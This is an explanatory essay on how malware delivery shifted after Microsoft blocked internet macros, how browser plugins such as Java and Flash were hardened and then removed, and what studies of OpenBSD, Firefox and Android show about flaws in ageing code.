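Criminals favoured disk images in 2022 partly because Windows put the mark of the web on a downloaded disk image but not on the documents inside it. Office therefore treated a macro document from a disk image as if it had not come from the internet, and showed the old warning with a button to enable macros. Microsoft partly fixed this in a November 2022 update, and CyberScoop reported that the leading criminal groups then used disk images much less. By 2023 the two main disk-image types, ISO and IMG, made up only about 3% and 1.4% of the containers that IBM saw in spam. IBM credited mail filters, which could easily block disk images because honest senders rarely email them.

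The use of shortcut files followed a similar pattern. Few initial access brokers, criminals who break into companies and sell the access to others, used them before April 2022. Four groups, including Emotet's operators, then started using them, and others followed. Use peaked in June and September 2022 and declined as gangs turned to other methods.

One of those methods was HTML smuggling, in which a web page sent as an attachment assembles the malicious file inside the victim's own browser. It rose sharply between June and October 2022, dropped off and came back in February 2023. IBM saw no notable use of it after May, and counted 96% less of it in 2023 than in 2022. IBM attributed the decline to security software on people's computers, which had started flagging browsers that appear to download something without any web traffic.

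Criminals adopted and abandoned OneNote documents fastest. Proofpoint counted six campaigns using them in December 2022 and more than 50 in January 2023, and the total passed 120 within a few months. Their use collapsed after March, before Microsoft's restrictions arrived in April. Microsoft had already announced the restrictions, so criminals seem to have reacted to the announcement, as they did with macros.

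Proofpoint initially expected Excel add-ins, files that extend what Excel can do, to become a popular replacement for macros. Their use increased only slightly, and in early 2023 Microsoft blocked add-ins that came from the internet.

Proofpoint described macros as a mainstay of malware delivery for almost two decades, but none of their replacements stayed in favour for much more than a year. The gangs lasted longer, switching from one method to the next. Darktrace's *QakNote Infections* describes how the operators of Qakbot, a widely used piece of malware, moved from macros to HTML smuggling, then to a newly disclosed Windows flaw, and then to OneNote. CyberScoop reported that TA570, a group that distributes Qakbot and had almost exclusively used macros, tried up to six methods in one month.

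Proofpoint took all this experimenting as evidence that the gangs had the time and skill to keep inventing. It must also have taken a lot of work, since a gang that replaces its method every few months has to build and test each new one, and filters may already recognise it. Gangs that copied others had less work to do. But Proofpoint said only that some of the more sophisticated criminals had the resources for such development, so it is unclear whether smaller operators gave up.

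During 2023, the gangs increasingly turned to links and PDFs. Offices need both, so filters have to assess each message individually. ZIP files were still the most common container, at 54% of those IBM saw.

Other criminals went back to old flaws that had long been patched. The one IBM saw most often in 2023 was in Office's Equation Editor, a tool for typing formulas. Campaigns using it peaked in March, May and July. IBM linked the increase to the loss of macros, and most of these campaigns spread cheap, widely sold malware such as password stealers. These attackers had moved to a less effective method, because an old flaw works only on computers whose owners haven't updated Office for years, whereas a macro had worked on any Windows computer whose user could be persuaded to click.

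### Did total harm fall?

IBM's figures on actual break-ins are better evidence on this question than counts of emails. In IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2024* (2024), phishing was the way in for 30% of the incidents its staff handled in 2023, down from 41% in 2022, and the number of phishing break-ins fell by 44%. IBM attributed the drop to companies getting better at stopping phishing and to attackers switching to logging in with stolen passwords, which rose from 16% of incidents to 30%.

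The macro block probably contributed to the fall in phishing, but IBM's category also includes links and fake login pages, so we can't tell how much. The rise in break-ins with stolen passwords looks like displacement on a larger scale, from one way of breaking in to another. But criminals had other reasons to prefer stolen passwords. IBM mentioned how many were for sale, and malware that collects them had surged that year. Some of the thefts may therefore have happened without the macro block, and those shouldn't be counted as displacement.

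Ransomware figures are also mixed. IBM handled 11.5% fewer ransomware cases in 2023, but the websites where gangs name their victims suggested that attacks rose worldwide. IBM attributed its drop to clients getting better at catching intruders before they could lock any files. If so, well-defended companies became safer that year, while everyone else, taken together, did not. The macro block protected everyone with a recent version of Office on Windows, but it covered only one method of attack.

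None of this shows that the block failed, since attacks in 2023 might have been much worse without it. Companies on the fastest update schedule got the block almost six months before those on the slowest, which accidentally created a comparison group. But a simple comparison would mislead, because the slow updaters are mostly large organisations, and many of them may already have switched on the 2016 policy.

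### What remains in 2026

Organisations can still allow macros, but those that do have to keep their lists of trusted folders, websites and publishers up to date. Microsoft warns that anyone who can save a file to a trusted location can put a macro there that will run, and it advises companies to control who has that access. Some files also lack the mark of the web. Files that OneDrive's syncing program downloads don't carry it, for example, which is convenient for colleagues but means that the block doesn't apply to them. Defenders therefore still have to work on macro security, even if they now have far fewer attacks to deal with.

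Microsoft has since restricted other old Office features that let a document run code or start other programs. It handled Dynamic Data Exchange, which lets Excel exchange data with other programs, the same way it handled macros. In January 2018 it gave customers settings to turn off the risky parts. In August 2019 it disabled one of them by default in subscription versions of Office, and in January 2022, according to Microsoft (2022), it disabled the feature in every supported version of Excel. The default came four years after the option, compared with six years for VBA macros.

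Microsoft next turned to ActiveX controls, which can run inside Office documents as well as in Internet Explorer. It disabled them by default in Office 2024 and then, in 2025, in the subscription versions. In October 2023 it had also announced that it would eventually remove VBScript from Windows, after a period in which customers could still install it as an optional extra. Criminals have often used this scripting language in email attachments. Some companies' VBA macros also depend on it and will need rewriting. Microsoft has not announced plans to remove VBA, which too many customers still use.

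Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) counted about 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026. By then, the main purpose of the malicious files and links in them was to steal passwords.

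## Browser plugins: could they be made safe, or only removed?

Browser makers removed plugins after nearly two decades of trying to make them safer, whereas Microsoft never removed macros from Office. The history of plugins therefore shows what both hardening and removal achieved. Hardening worked for Java, which criminals had largely stopped attacking by the time the main browsers dropped it. It worked less well for Flash, which remained the main target of exploit kits for as long as browsers ran it without asking the user. Removing plugins closed both routes of attack, but browsers still run code written by strangers, and some of the risk moved to that code.

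### What plugins could do

ActiveX controls were small programs that websites used to add videos, games or toolbars to Internet Explorer. Once a user accepted a control, it could do anything the user could do. Java applets were also small programs from websites, but they ran in a sandbox. According to Stein and Stewart's *The World Wide Web Security FAQ*, applets could not normally run system commands or load system libraries, and they could connect only to the server they came from. Netscape's browser also kept applets away from the user's files.

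Flash and Silverlight were designed to restrict what the files they played could do, but each player was a large program, and a flaw in it could let a malicious file do anything the player could.

The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten compared the two older designs, Java and ActiveX, in his slides *Java Security*. The risk with Java was that hostile code would break out of the sandbox, while ActiveX users might trust too many programs. In *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security*, Hopwood (1997) asked whether either would be secure if programmers fixed every bug. This is the distinction between flaws and feature abuse. Without bugs, Java would have confined a hostile applet, but ActiveX would still have run any hostile control that the user accepted.

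In March 1996 Felten and his colleague Drew Dean announced that they had written a Java applet that could delete a file on the user's disk. Netscape fixed the bug, but Felten's group concluded in a paper that year that Java "in its current form cannot easily be made secure" without significant redesign. Stein and Stewart disagreed, and thought Java was much better than other kinds of active web content, which had little or no security.

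Felten blamed most of the break-outs on failures of type safety, the rule that a program cannot treat one kind of data as if it were another. Java's sandbox depended on this rule. The diagnosis held up well. Microsoft reported that the Java exploit it encountered most often in late 2015 worked by making Java treat a variable as the wrong type.

### Why one plugin on every computer was a good target

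An exploit kit checks which browser and plugins a visitor has and picks the attack most likely to work. Its owner therefore wants flaws in software that nearly everyone has. Chromium Blog (2012) published the share of Chrome users who had loaded each plugin in a 28-day period, based on more than 20 million people who had agreed to share statistics. The figures were 99.9% for Flash, 26% for Silverlight and 12% for Java. Flash also ran on every major operating system, so an attacker could reuse much of their work against both Windows and Mac users.

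Java fits this explanation less well. Few Chrome users loaded it, yet *Internet Explorer begins blocking out-of-date ActiveX controls* (2014) reported that Java exploits made up between 84.6% and 98.5% of Microsoft's exploit-kit detections in each month of 2013. This is probably partly because Google counted people who used Java, while criminals cared about how many had it installed. A hostile page could start the plugin itself, even if the user had never knowingly opened an applet, so an old copy that someone had installed for one website and forgotten was still useful to an attacker.

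HotHardware's *New MS Security Report Shows Infections Down, Malicious Java Exploits Way Up* quotes Microsoft's report on late 2010, which observed that malware written in Java had existed for years before attackers paid much attention to Java's flaws. Years with few attacks were therefore poor evidence that a plugin was safe.

### Signatures and questions

Microsoft originally protected ActiveX with a signing system called Authenticode. Internet Explorer checked who had signed a control, then let the user decide whether to run it. Hopwood pointed out that ActiveX made no other check, whereas Java also examined the code itself. Tech Monitor described Authenticode as providing accountability rather than security, and reported that Felten doubted it provided even accountability.

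Developers could also mark a control as safe for web pages to operate. The mark applied on every page, so a developer had to foresee every way a hostile page might misuse the control. Microsoft wrongly marked one of its own Office controls as safe. CERT/CC's *Office 2000 UA Control incorrectly marked safe for scripting* (2000) warned that a web page or email could use it to switch off Office's macro warnings and then run code. The control was a confused deputy, a program that an attacker can trick into misusing its authority.

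According to Microsoft's *ActiveX Security*, Internet Explorer 7 began disabling most controls already on a user's computer until the user allowed them, while leaving common ones available. This reduced the number of controls that a hostile page could reach without the user's permission, but it did not protect the popular ones, which criminals most wanted to exploit.

Click-to-play, which later browsers applied to plugins generally, followed the same principle. The browser showed an empty box and loaded the plugin only if the user clicked the box. This stopped a hidden file on a web page from starting a plugin unnoticed, though a user could still click on something harmful. Flash was mostly exempt. In 2013, Mozilla planned to make every plugin click-to-play except the current version of Flash. Chrome's block on older plugins, which began in January 2014, did not affect its built-in copy of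 Flash because that copy used a different interface.

### How Java stopped being worth attacking

Patches often reached Java users too late, and old flaws remained exploitable because people kept old copies. Oracle, which maintained Java, fixed the type-confusion flaw in June 2012, and criminals began exploiting it early the next month. More than three years later, it was still the Java flaw that Microsoft most often saw exploited. Every other common Java exploit in late 2015 also used a flaw that Oracle had patched years before.

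In January 2014, Java began requiring a digital signature on every applet that ran in a browser, unless the user changed the setting. That September, Internet Explorer began blocking outdated versions of Java, using a list that Microsoft kept up to date. The Register's *Now even Internet Explorer will throw lousy old Java into the abyss* (2014) noted that Chrome and Firefox already blocked outdated plugins.

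Internet Explorer's block was mild, since users could click "Run this time" and it did not apply to a company's internal sites. Microsoft still delayed it by thirty days after customers complained, much as it later paused the macro block. One commenter on the announcement wrote that most large firms were still fixing their applications to comply with Java's new signing rule.

Java applets made up almost half of the malicious objects that Microsoft detected on web pages in some quarters of 2014, but they were negligible by the end of 2015, according to Microsoft (2016), which attributed the decline to changes in Java and Internet Explorer. NTT Group's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2016) partly credited Java's default block on unsigned applets. Several defences arrived within a year, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributed. Java was also losing users. The share of Chrome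 users who launched it in a month fell from 8.9% in September 2013 to 3.7% in October 2014.

Strict defaults worked for Java, since most attackers had left before browsers fully removed support for it. In September 2015, Chrome stopped supporting the plugin interface that Java used, while Firefox still supported it at the end of that year. But most of the attackers seem to have moved to Flash. Security Affairs' *Almost 90% of Java black hats migrate to softer footling Flash targets* quotes Microsoft's finding that attackers shifted in 2014 from targeting Java and Flash about equally to focusing over 90% on Flash. *The art of reverse-engineering Flash exploits* (Oh, 2016), by a Microsoft researcher, also describes attackers returning to Flash and attributes this to better protection for Java and browsers.

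### Making Flash harder to attack

Adobe had decided early on that it could not remove every flaw from Flash. Its security chief, Brad Arkin, told eWeek in 2012 that finding and fixing every bug in its software would be "infeasible". He said that finding a bug was fairly easy but writing an attack that worked every time was much harder, so Adobe tried to make reliable attacks even harder to write.

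One way to make plugins safer was to put Flash in a sandbox, so that an attacker who took over the player would need a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer. Adobe had done this with its PDF reader in November 2010. The Register's *Adobe adds Flash sandboxing to Firefox* (2012) quotes an Adobe researcher who had not seen any successful real-world attacks on the new reader since then. Adobe hoped for similar results from Flash in Firefox. Google finished sandboxing Flash in Chrome on Windows, Mac, Linux and Chrome OS in November 2012 (Hess, *Securing Flash Player for our Mac users*, 2012).

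The hoped-for results did not come. Flash files made up between 93.3% and 99.2% of the malicious objects that Microsoft found on web pages in each quarter of 2015. Flash's share rose partly because Java had dropped out, but it still suggests that criminals had not given up on Flash.

Automatic updates also helped, but unevenly. Chrome updated its built-in Flash along with the browser. Adobe said that hundreds of millions of Flash users updated within six weeks of a new version. Recorded Future's *Is Flash's Exploit Crown Slipping?* (2018) criticized that pace as too slow, because attackers who exploit a new flaw do so within two weeks on average. Microsoft found five Flash flaws newly added to exploit kits in 2014, and attackers used three of them within ten days of the flaws becoming public.

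The most ambitious defence came in July 2015. That month, somebody leaked the files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spying tools to governments. The files included attacks on Flash flaws that Adobe did not know about, and these attacks appeared in exploit kits at once. Adobe and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, were already working on the protections described in Brand and Evans (2015). Attackers had been using one convenient method of corrupting memory to exploit many different flaws. One protection kept the data they usually corrupted apart from the rest of Flash's memory, and another shut Flash down if it detected tampering with that data. These protections were more efficient than a patch because they could block attacks on flaws nobody had found yet.

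Brand and Evans expected a "cat-and-mouse-game", and it began quickly. Adobe had to rework one of the protections within weeks, after Evans (2015) and his colleagues found three ways around it. Adobe added further protections that December. Tripwire reported that less than a month after the announcement, a buyer was offering $100,000 for a new way to exploit Flash.

*The Year In Flash* (Silvanovich, 2016) is the best account of what a year of this work achieved. Natalie Silvanovich, a member of Project Zero, had reported about a third of Flash's known vulnerabilities. By the middle of 2016, her rate of finding bugs had fallen from about one a day to about one a week. The protections had made bugs harder to exploit, especially the less useful ones. Some types of bug were becoming scarce, but others were replacing them.

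Attackers still found flaws in Flash after it was hardened. Silvanovich's timeline includes six zero-days, flaws that attackers were using before Adobe had a patch, between October 2015 and June 2016. One of them did not work against the latest protections, so it endangered only people with older versions of Flash. Recorded Future's *New Kit, Same Player* found that the first zero-day after the new protections spread to seven exploit kits, more than any other flaw in the study. This was probably because hardening had stopped many older exploits from working on updated machines, which made each one that still worked more useful to attackers.

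### Counting the shift from Java to Flash

NTT Group's rankings of the flaws that exploit kits used most show the rise of Flash, and Recorded Future's show its decline.

| Year | NTT Group's top ten | Recorded Future's top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8 Java, 1 Flash | |
| 2014 | 4 Java, 4 Flash | |
| 2015 | 10 Flash | 8 Flash |
| 2016 | | 6 Flash |
| 2017 | | 3 Flash |

The two counts for 2015 differ because the companies were counting different things. NTT Group listed the flaws that appeared most often in kits released that year, drawing on two specialist blogs that tracked them. Recorded Future's *Gone in a Flash* ranked flaws by how often websites, criminal forums and social media mentioned them in connection with one of 108 kits, without examining the kits themselves. The number of mentions may depend on news coverage as much as on attacks.

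The two lists also cover different periods. Recorded Future stopped counting at the end of September 2015, so its list for that year omits an October zero-day that seven exploit kits later adopted. That flaw appears in NTT Group's list for 2015 and in Recorded Future's for 2016.

NTT Group's list also seems to contain a mistake. It has eleven entries despite its title, all labelled "Adobe Flash", but Recorded Future identifies one of them as a flaw in Internet Explorer. Without it, ten Flash flaws remain, so the headline is nearly right. Recorded Future's other two flaws in 2015 were the Internet Explorer one and one in Microsoft software that included Silverlight, so the companies disagreed about very little.

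The later figures are harder to compare, because for 2017 Recorded Future also counted flaws used in phishing campaigns, which often rely on Office documents. Microsoft products took seven of the ten places that year. Some of the drop from six Flash flaws to three must come from the wider count, but it isn't clear how much.

None of these rankings measures the number of attacks, and a kit with ten Flash flaws might infect fewer people than a kit with one. The number of known flaws can also mislead. NTT Group counted 76 Flash vulnerabilities made public in 2014 and 313 in 2015, but researchers like Silvanovich were looking much harder by then, and Adobe could fix each bug they reported.

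### Taking plugins out

Removal was slow even after browser makers had decided on it. Google announced in September 2013 that Chrome would drop NPAPI, the old plugin interface, and hoped to finish by the end of 2014. It first blocked most plugins by default but exempted the most popular. *The Final Countdown for NPAPI* (Chromium Blog, November 2014) gives the share of users who launched each plugin in a month.

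| Plugin | September 2013 | October 2014 | Share of its users lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% | 99% |
| Unity (games) | 9.1% | 1.9% | 79% |
| Java | 8.9% | 3.7% | 58% |
| Silverlight | 15% | 11% | 27% |
| Google Talk | 8.7% | 7% | 20% |

Use of Google Earth's plugin almost disappeared within eight months, while Silverlight lost only about a quarter of its users in a year. VentureBeat (2014) reported that overall plugin use was falling more slowly than Google had hoped, and that under a new timetable Chrome would block all remaining plugins by default in January 2015, disable the plugin interface in April and delete it in September.

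Flash lasted longer because far more of the web depended on it. Chrome began seriously restricting it in 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that Chrome would block more than 90% of the web's Flash from that September and make HTML5, the web's own standard for video and other media, the default by December. After that, sites needed the user's permission to run Flash.

In July 2017 Adobe announced in *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* that it would stop updating and distributing Flash at the end of 2020, because open web standards could now do most of what plugins had pioneered. Adobe said it had planned the change with Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and that it would keep issuing security patches until the end because whole businesses in games, education and video relied on Flash. It ended support on schedule, more than ten years after Steve Jobs's letter about keeping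 Flash off the iPhone.

Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome*, published on the day of Adobe's announcement, reported that the share of Chrome's desktop users who visited a site with Flash each day had fallen from 80% to 17% in three years. By early 2018, according to a headline on Slashdot, it was under 8%. One reader there objected that people naturally used Flash less because Chrome had made it harder to use. Recorded Future also wondered whether Chrome's default was a cause of the decline or an effect. It was probably both. Browsers could restrict Flash because sites were leaving it, and the restrictions gave sites more reason to leave.

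### Hardening, falling use or arrests?

Attacks by exploit kits fell steeply in 2016, while Flash was still common. SecurityWeek's *Flash Player Remains Main Target of Exploit Kits* links to an earlier SecurityWeek headline that put the drop at 96% since April. The most likely explanation is that the kits' suppliers disappeared, since Flash's users and flaws cannot have disappeared that fast. In October 2015, Cisco disrupted servers that carried up to half the activity of Angler, the leading kit. It estimated that those servers alone targeted up to 90,000 people a day and brought in over $30 million a year. Recorded Future reported that Angler's use "virtually died" after several arrests in Russia in 2016. Researchers exposed much of the network behind another kit, Nuclear, and the operators of a third, Neutrino, took it off the public market.

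Arrests do not usually close a profitable trade for long, and at first other exploit kits seemed likely to take over. Criminals could rent RIG for $200 a week, and Sundown was growing by copying its rivals. Both still relied heavily on Flash. But Recorded Future wrote in 2018 that criminals were using exploit kits less and less. It attributed the decline of Flash as a target mainly to people using Flash less, and suggested that some criminals had switched to software that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

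The credit for reducing infections can't be divided into fixed percentages, because the effects of different defenses multiply. Suppose an exploit kit gets 100,000 visitors, 80% of their browsers run Flash without asking the user, and the exploit works on a tenth of those. It infects 8,000 computers. If only 20% of browsers still run Flash without asking, it infects 2,000. If better memory protection halves the exploit's success rate instead, it infects 4,000. With both changes, it infects 1,000. Restricting Flash therefore prevents 6,000 infections if it comes first, but only 3,000 if it comes after the memory protection.

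The risk from Flash depended on how many browsers would run it without asking, because a hostile page could supply its own Flash file. Chrome's change at the end of 2016 cut that number sharply, regardless of how many people still encountered Flash on ordinary websites, which is what Google's 80% and 17% measure. Falling use mattered mostly because it made the new default acceptable.

Arrests best explain the sudden collapse in 2016. Stricter defaults and the shrinking number of browsers that would run Flash best explain why no other kit rebuilt Angler's business. Hardening the player made exploits scarcer and more expensive, but on its own it had not driven criminals away by the time of the arrests. Java is the better case for hardening, but even there the decisive measures seem to have been those that stopped the plugin from running rather than those that made it safer.

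### What moved into the browser

Browsers now do the work that plugins did, and they run programs from almost every page people visit. Most of these programs are in JavaScript, which is unrelated to Java. A hostile page may be able to exploit a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, much as it would once have exploited one in Flash. Daily Security Review's *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day; V8 Flaw Chains for OS Access* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Google had patched five actively exploited Chrome flaws that year.

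Those five zero-days are evidence that removing plugins did not solve the whole problem. The number of zero-days is a poor guide to harm, however, because it includes only the flaws that somebody caught and gives an attack on one journalist the same weight as an attack on a million shoppers. A flaw in V8 is also probably less dangerous than a flaw in an old plugin. V8 runs inside Chrome's sandbox, so an attacker usually needs a second flaw to take control of the computer, whereas NPAPI plugins had the user's full permissions from the start. Chrome also updates itself, so an old copy is less likely to survive for years as old copies of Java did.

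Google still has to pay to defend its browser against hostile pages. It describes a continuous cycle in which its staff find, assess and fix a bug, then release an update that protects users only when they restart the browser. It has used language models to help find bugs since 2023. Chromium developers are building a stronger sandbox with Microsoft, a project they expect to last several quarters, and are rewriting parts of the browser in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The defence of browsers against hostile pages has not settled in volume or cost, unlike plugin attacks, which have settled in volume and, for anyone without an old system to maintain, in cost.

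### Do extensions prove that removal fails?

Browser extensions are the other place where strangers' code still has real power. Removing plugins made extensions somewhat less powerful. Until 2013 a developer could include an NPAPI plugin in a Chrome extension, which gave it all the plugin's powers. Google banned new extensions with NPAPI plugins from its store that September and planned to withdraw the remaining ones a year later. Without plugins, extensions had to work mostly through the browser.

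Google has since tightened the rules again with Manifest V3, its current standard for Chrome extensions. It bans extensions from fetching new code after installation. It also stops most of them from intercepting and altering web requests themselves, so they give the browser a list of rules to apply instead.

These limits help less when an attacker takes over an honest developer's account. In December 2024 someone tricked an employee of Cyberhaven, a data-security company, and published a hostile version of its Chrome extension, which had about 400,000 users. Investigators found that the same campaign had compromised more than 30 other extensions, with about 2.6 million users between them. The hostile code followed the rule that code must be part of the extension, and it came from the developer's real account. It reached users through automatic updates, which had done much to protect people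 from old versions of Flash.

Critics of removal can make a good case from this. Browser makers spent years getting rid of plugins, yet criminals can still reach millions of people through third-party code in the browser. On this view, removal only moved the problem, and the makers would have done better to put that effort into controlling what all third-party code can do.

Defenders of removal can reply that extensions did not replace plugins, since the two existed at the same time and video and games moved to web standards. The attacks also differ, because a hostile page could start a plugin on a visitor's computer but cannot silently install an extension. The attacker has to deceive the user or a developer, or buy an extension that people already trust. And since nobody removed extensions, their continuing problems fit the view that only removal works.

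This reply is sound, but it makes the case for removal rather narrow. If every feature that still causes trouble counts as one that nobody has removed yet, no evidence could disprove the theory, and it doesn't help decide what to do about features that people need. Removing extensions would take away password managers and ad blockers, some of which make their users safer. A fair test would compare the combined harm from hostile pages and extensions before and after plugins disappeared. Nobody seems to have published one, and it would be hard to do because the old records count exploits that security software detected, while the new ones count people who had installed an extension.

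## Do the flaws in ageing software run out?

Old code seems to lose its flaws, but slowly, and only while people keep looking for them. The program as a whole may get no safer, because its makers usually keep adding new code with new flaws. Flash's record can't be used to separate these effects, because its count of known flaws quadrupled in 2015 while researchers were searching much harder. Better evidence comes from open-source software, whose full history anyone can inspect, and from Android, where Google sharply cut the number of new flaws of one kind.

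### A stock that fills and drains

A program contains a stock of flaws that nobody has found yet. Each year people find and fix some fraction of them, *f*, and programmers add a number of new ones, *n*. If the stock is *S* this year, next year it will be

*S* − *f* × *S* + *n*

The number of flaws in a program falls whenever engineers fix more than they add. If they add *n* flaws a year and fix a fraction *f* of the remaining ones, the number eventually settles at *n* divided by *f*. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws and its engineers fix 20% of the remaining ones every year. They fix 200 in the first year, so the number falls that year if they add fewer than 200.

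| New flaws each year | Stock after 5 years | Stock after 10 years | Level it approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 328 | 107 | 0 |
| 100 | 664 | 554 | 500 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1,336 | 1,446 | 1,500 |

The engineers fix 200 flaws in the first year in every row, so you can't tell from one year's count of fixes whether the stock of flaws is shrinking.

The third row does not mean the effort was wasted, though it is easy to read that way. Whelan (2004), in *Paper announcement*, a message to a security mailing list, compared this mistake to that of a man bailing out a leaking ship who sees that the water level has not gone down and decides to trim the sails instead.

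### Rescorla's doubts

Whelan was replying to the announcement of Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which argued that efforts to find flaws had little measurable effect. Rescorla used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of publicly known flaws.

He first counted the flaws found in each quarter after the release of four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), RedHat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). None showed a clear downward trend. He then dated 1,391 flaws by the first version that contained them, and compared those introduced in 1997, 1998, 1999 and 2000. Only the flaws from 1999 were found at a clearly declining rate. When he pooled all the data and ignored biases that he knew would exaggerate the decline, he got a half-life of about 2.5 years, the time it would take people to find half of the remaining flaws. His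 data were also consistent with a stock of flaws that was not shrinking at all.

Rescorla drew a startling conclusion from this. Announcing a flaw along with its patch tells criminals about it while many users are still unprotected. Keeping quiet does harm only if a criminal finds the same flaw independently. If *p* is the chance of that, announcing the flaw reduces the expected damage only when

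*p* × (*C*private + *C*public) > *C*public

Here *C*private is the damage criminals do while only they know about the flaw, and *C*public is the damage after everyone knows. If *C*private is $2 million and *C*public is $10 million, *p* has to be above 83%. But if a program has a vast number of flaws that hardly shrinks, two people will seldom find the same one, so *p* will be close to zero.

One critic objected that in his experience people often found the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that nobody had studied the question enough to settle it. He also admitted that his data were poor and that he had no measure of how hard people were searching for bugs. His conclusion also depended on slow patching, and he noted that automatic updates would strengthen the case for announcing flaws. Browsers such as Chrome now update automatically.

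### OpenBSD's old code

Two years later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter examined the same question in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first. The researchers chose OpenBSD because, if even its flaws were not running out, other systems' flaws presumably weren't either.

"Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?" (2006) traced 140 flaws in the OpenBSD operating system, reported between May 1998 and November 2005, through old versions of the source code to find when each first appeared. It found that 62% were "foundational", meaning they were already in the first version studied. This was mostly because old code made up most of the system. At least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed in seven and a half years.

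Reports of foundational flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. According to the only one of seven statistical models that fitted the data, people were finding one every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end, by which time they had found about two thirds of all the foundational flaws. Even finding the first half of the flaws that people eventually reported took at least 2.6 years.

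Ozment and Schechter attributed their disagreement with Rescorla to his data and his use of only two models. His source, ICAT, often failed to list older versions that contained a flaw, so flaws could look younger than they were. But Rescorla had considered this error and argued that it would make flaws seem to run out faster. If he was right, correcting the dates should have weakened the evidence of a decline.

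Time and the choice of system probably explain more of the difference between the two studies' results. In OpenBSD the decline became statistically significant only after six years, and two of Rescorla's four systems had been out for only about three years. Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris had been out for about seven, and Rescorla's version of the same test detected a decline at the end of their records, but he discounted it because he thought the data there were incomplete. OpenBSD's record shows that old code can improve, but it may not be typical, because its team hunted for flaws as a matter of policy.

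A larger data set had already weakened the result once. Ozment later added a note to *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* telling readers to use the 2006 figures, because they showed the decline in flaws found in OpenBSD starting later and going more slowly than he had first estimated.

Neither side could measure how much effort went into looking for flaws, and reports may fall because people lose interest. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people committing security fixes to the Mozilla and Tomcat projects changed in proportion to the number of fixes. It is hard to tell whether more flaws brought in more people or more people found more flaws.

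A longer record supports Ozment and Schechter. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* by Shi, Zou and colleagues extends the OpenBSD study to 22 years and 263 flaws, and adds 1,630 flaws from nine years of Firefox. The number of known flaws per line fell in both programs. In newly written code, that rate went up and down with no lasting improvement, so developers were not reliably making fewer mistakes. The most recent versions also look better than they are, because people have had less time to find their flaws.

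### How long flaws live

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured how long 5,914 flaws stayed in the code of 11 open-source projects. The average was about four years, and it ranged from about two in Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. This understates the true average, because undiscovered flaws have no recorded lifetime.

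The flaws that developers fixed were also getting older, by about 43 days each year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought the more likely explanation was that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them. If developers had instead been adding few flaws and clearing a backlog of very old ones, the mix of old and new flaws would have changed, but the distribution of ages kept the same shape as the ages increased. More hopefully, the researchers found that code with flaws was younger on average than the rest of the code, and that the gap was widening in Chromium and some other projects. Perhaps the oldest parts of those programs were maturing.

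Better tools had less effect on lifetimes than one might expect. In Linux, the lifetimes of memory flaws continued to follow those of other flaws even after fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, became common in open-source projects around 2016. Fuzzing should have cleared out old memory errors and then caught new ones quickly. In 2019, fuzzers were still finding flaws more than 13 years old in Linux's USB code, although an earlier round of fuzzing had already found a batch there. Developers had also fixed over 3,000 Linux bugs found by fuzzers, but most of these never entered the official catalogue of flaws, so the study could not measure the full benefit of fuzzing.

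A flaw's lifetime in the code ends when developers publish a fix, but the flaw remains on every computer whose owner does not install it. Criminals were still using the Equation Editor flaw more than five years after Microsoft patched it. Even fixed flaws therefore disappear only as people update or replace their machines.

### Android turns off the tap

Google's work on Android is the best test of what happens when programmers introduce fewer new flaws. It covers memory-safety flaws, which are mistakes in how a program uses memory, such as writing past the end of the space set aside for some data. These mistakes are easy to make in the older languages C and C++, but newer languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of them automatically.

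Around 2019, the Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place. Google (2024) reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

The counts matter too, because a share can fall just because other flaws become more common. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, when Google had projected 36. If the shares and counts cover the same flaws, and the projection was right, Android's total fell from about 290 vulnerabilities in 2019 to 150 in 2024, while flaws of all other kinds rose from about 70 to about 114. The overall fall would then have come entirely from memory-safety flaws, the one kind that Google had tackled at its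 source.

Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code and become rarer as code ages. The number left after *t* years is

*N* × e^(−*t*/*L*)

where *N* is the starting number and *L* is the average lifetime. The half-life is about 0.69 times *L*. Google's own experience suggests an average lifetime of 2.5 years, which gives a half-life of about 1.7 years. The average from Alexopoulos and colleagues gives 2.9 years.

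If a program has 1,000 memory flaws and its developers stop adding any, 135 are left after five years and 18 after ten, using Google's lifetime. Using the longer lifetime, 296 are left after five years and 88 after ten. This is why Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code.

A company can therefore make its software much safer without rewriting the old code. Google simulated a code base that doubled every six years and took ten years to move its new code to safe languages. Memory-safety flaws dropped well before the end, even though the total amount of unsafe code had grown.

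The comparison with radioactive decay can mislead, because a flaw goes away only when somebody finds and fixes it. If Google stopped searching, the old flaws would stay in the code for attackers to find. Google also improved its remaining C and C++ code during these years, so some of the fall may have come from that work. There is no version of Android that kept the old languages to compare against.

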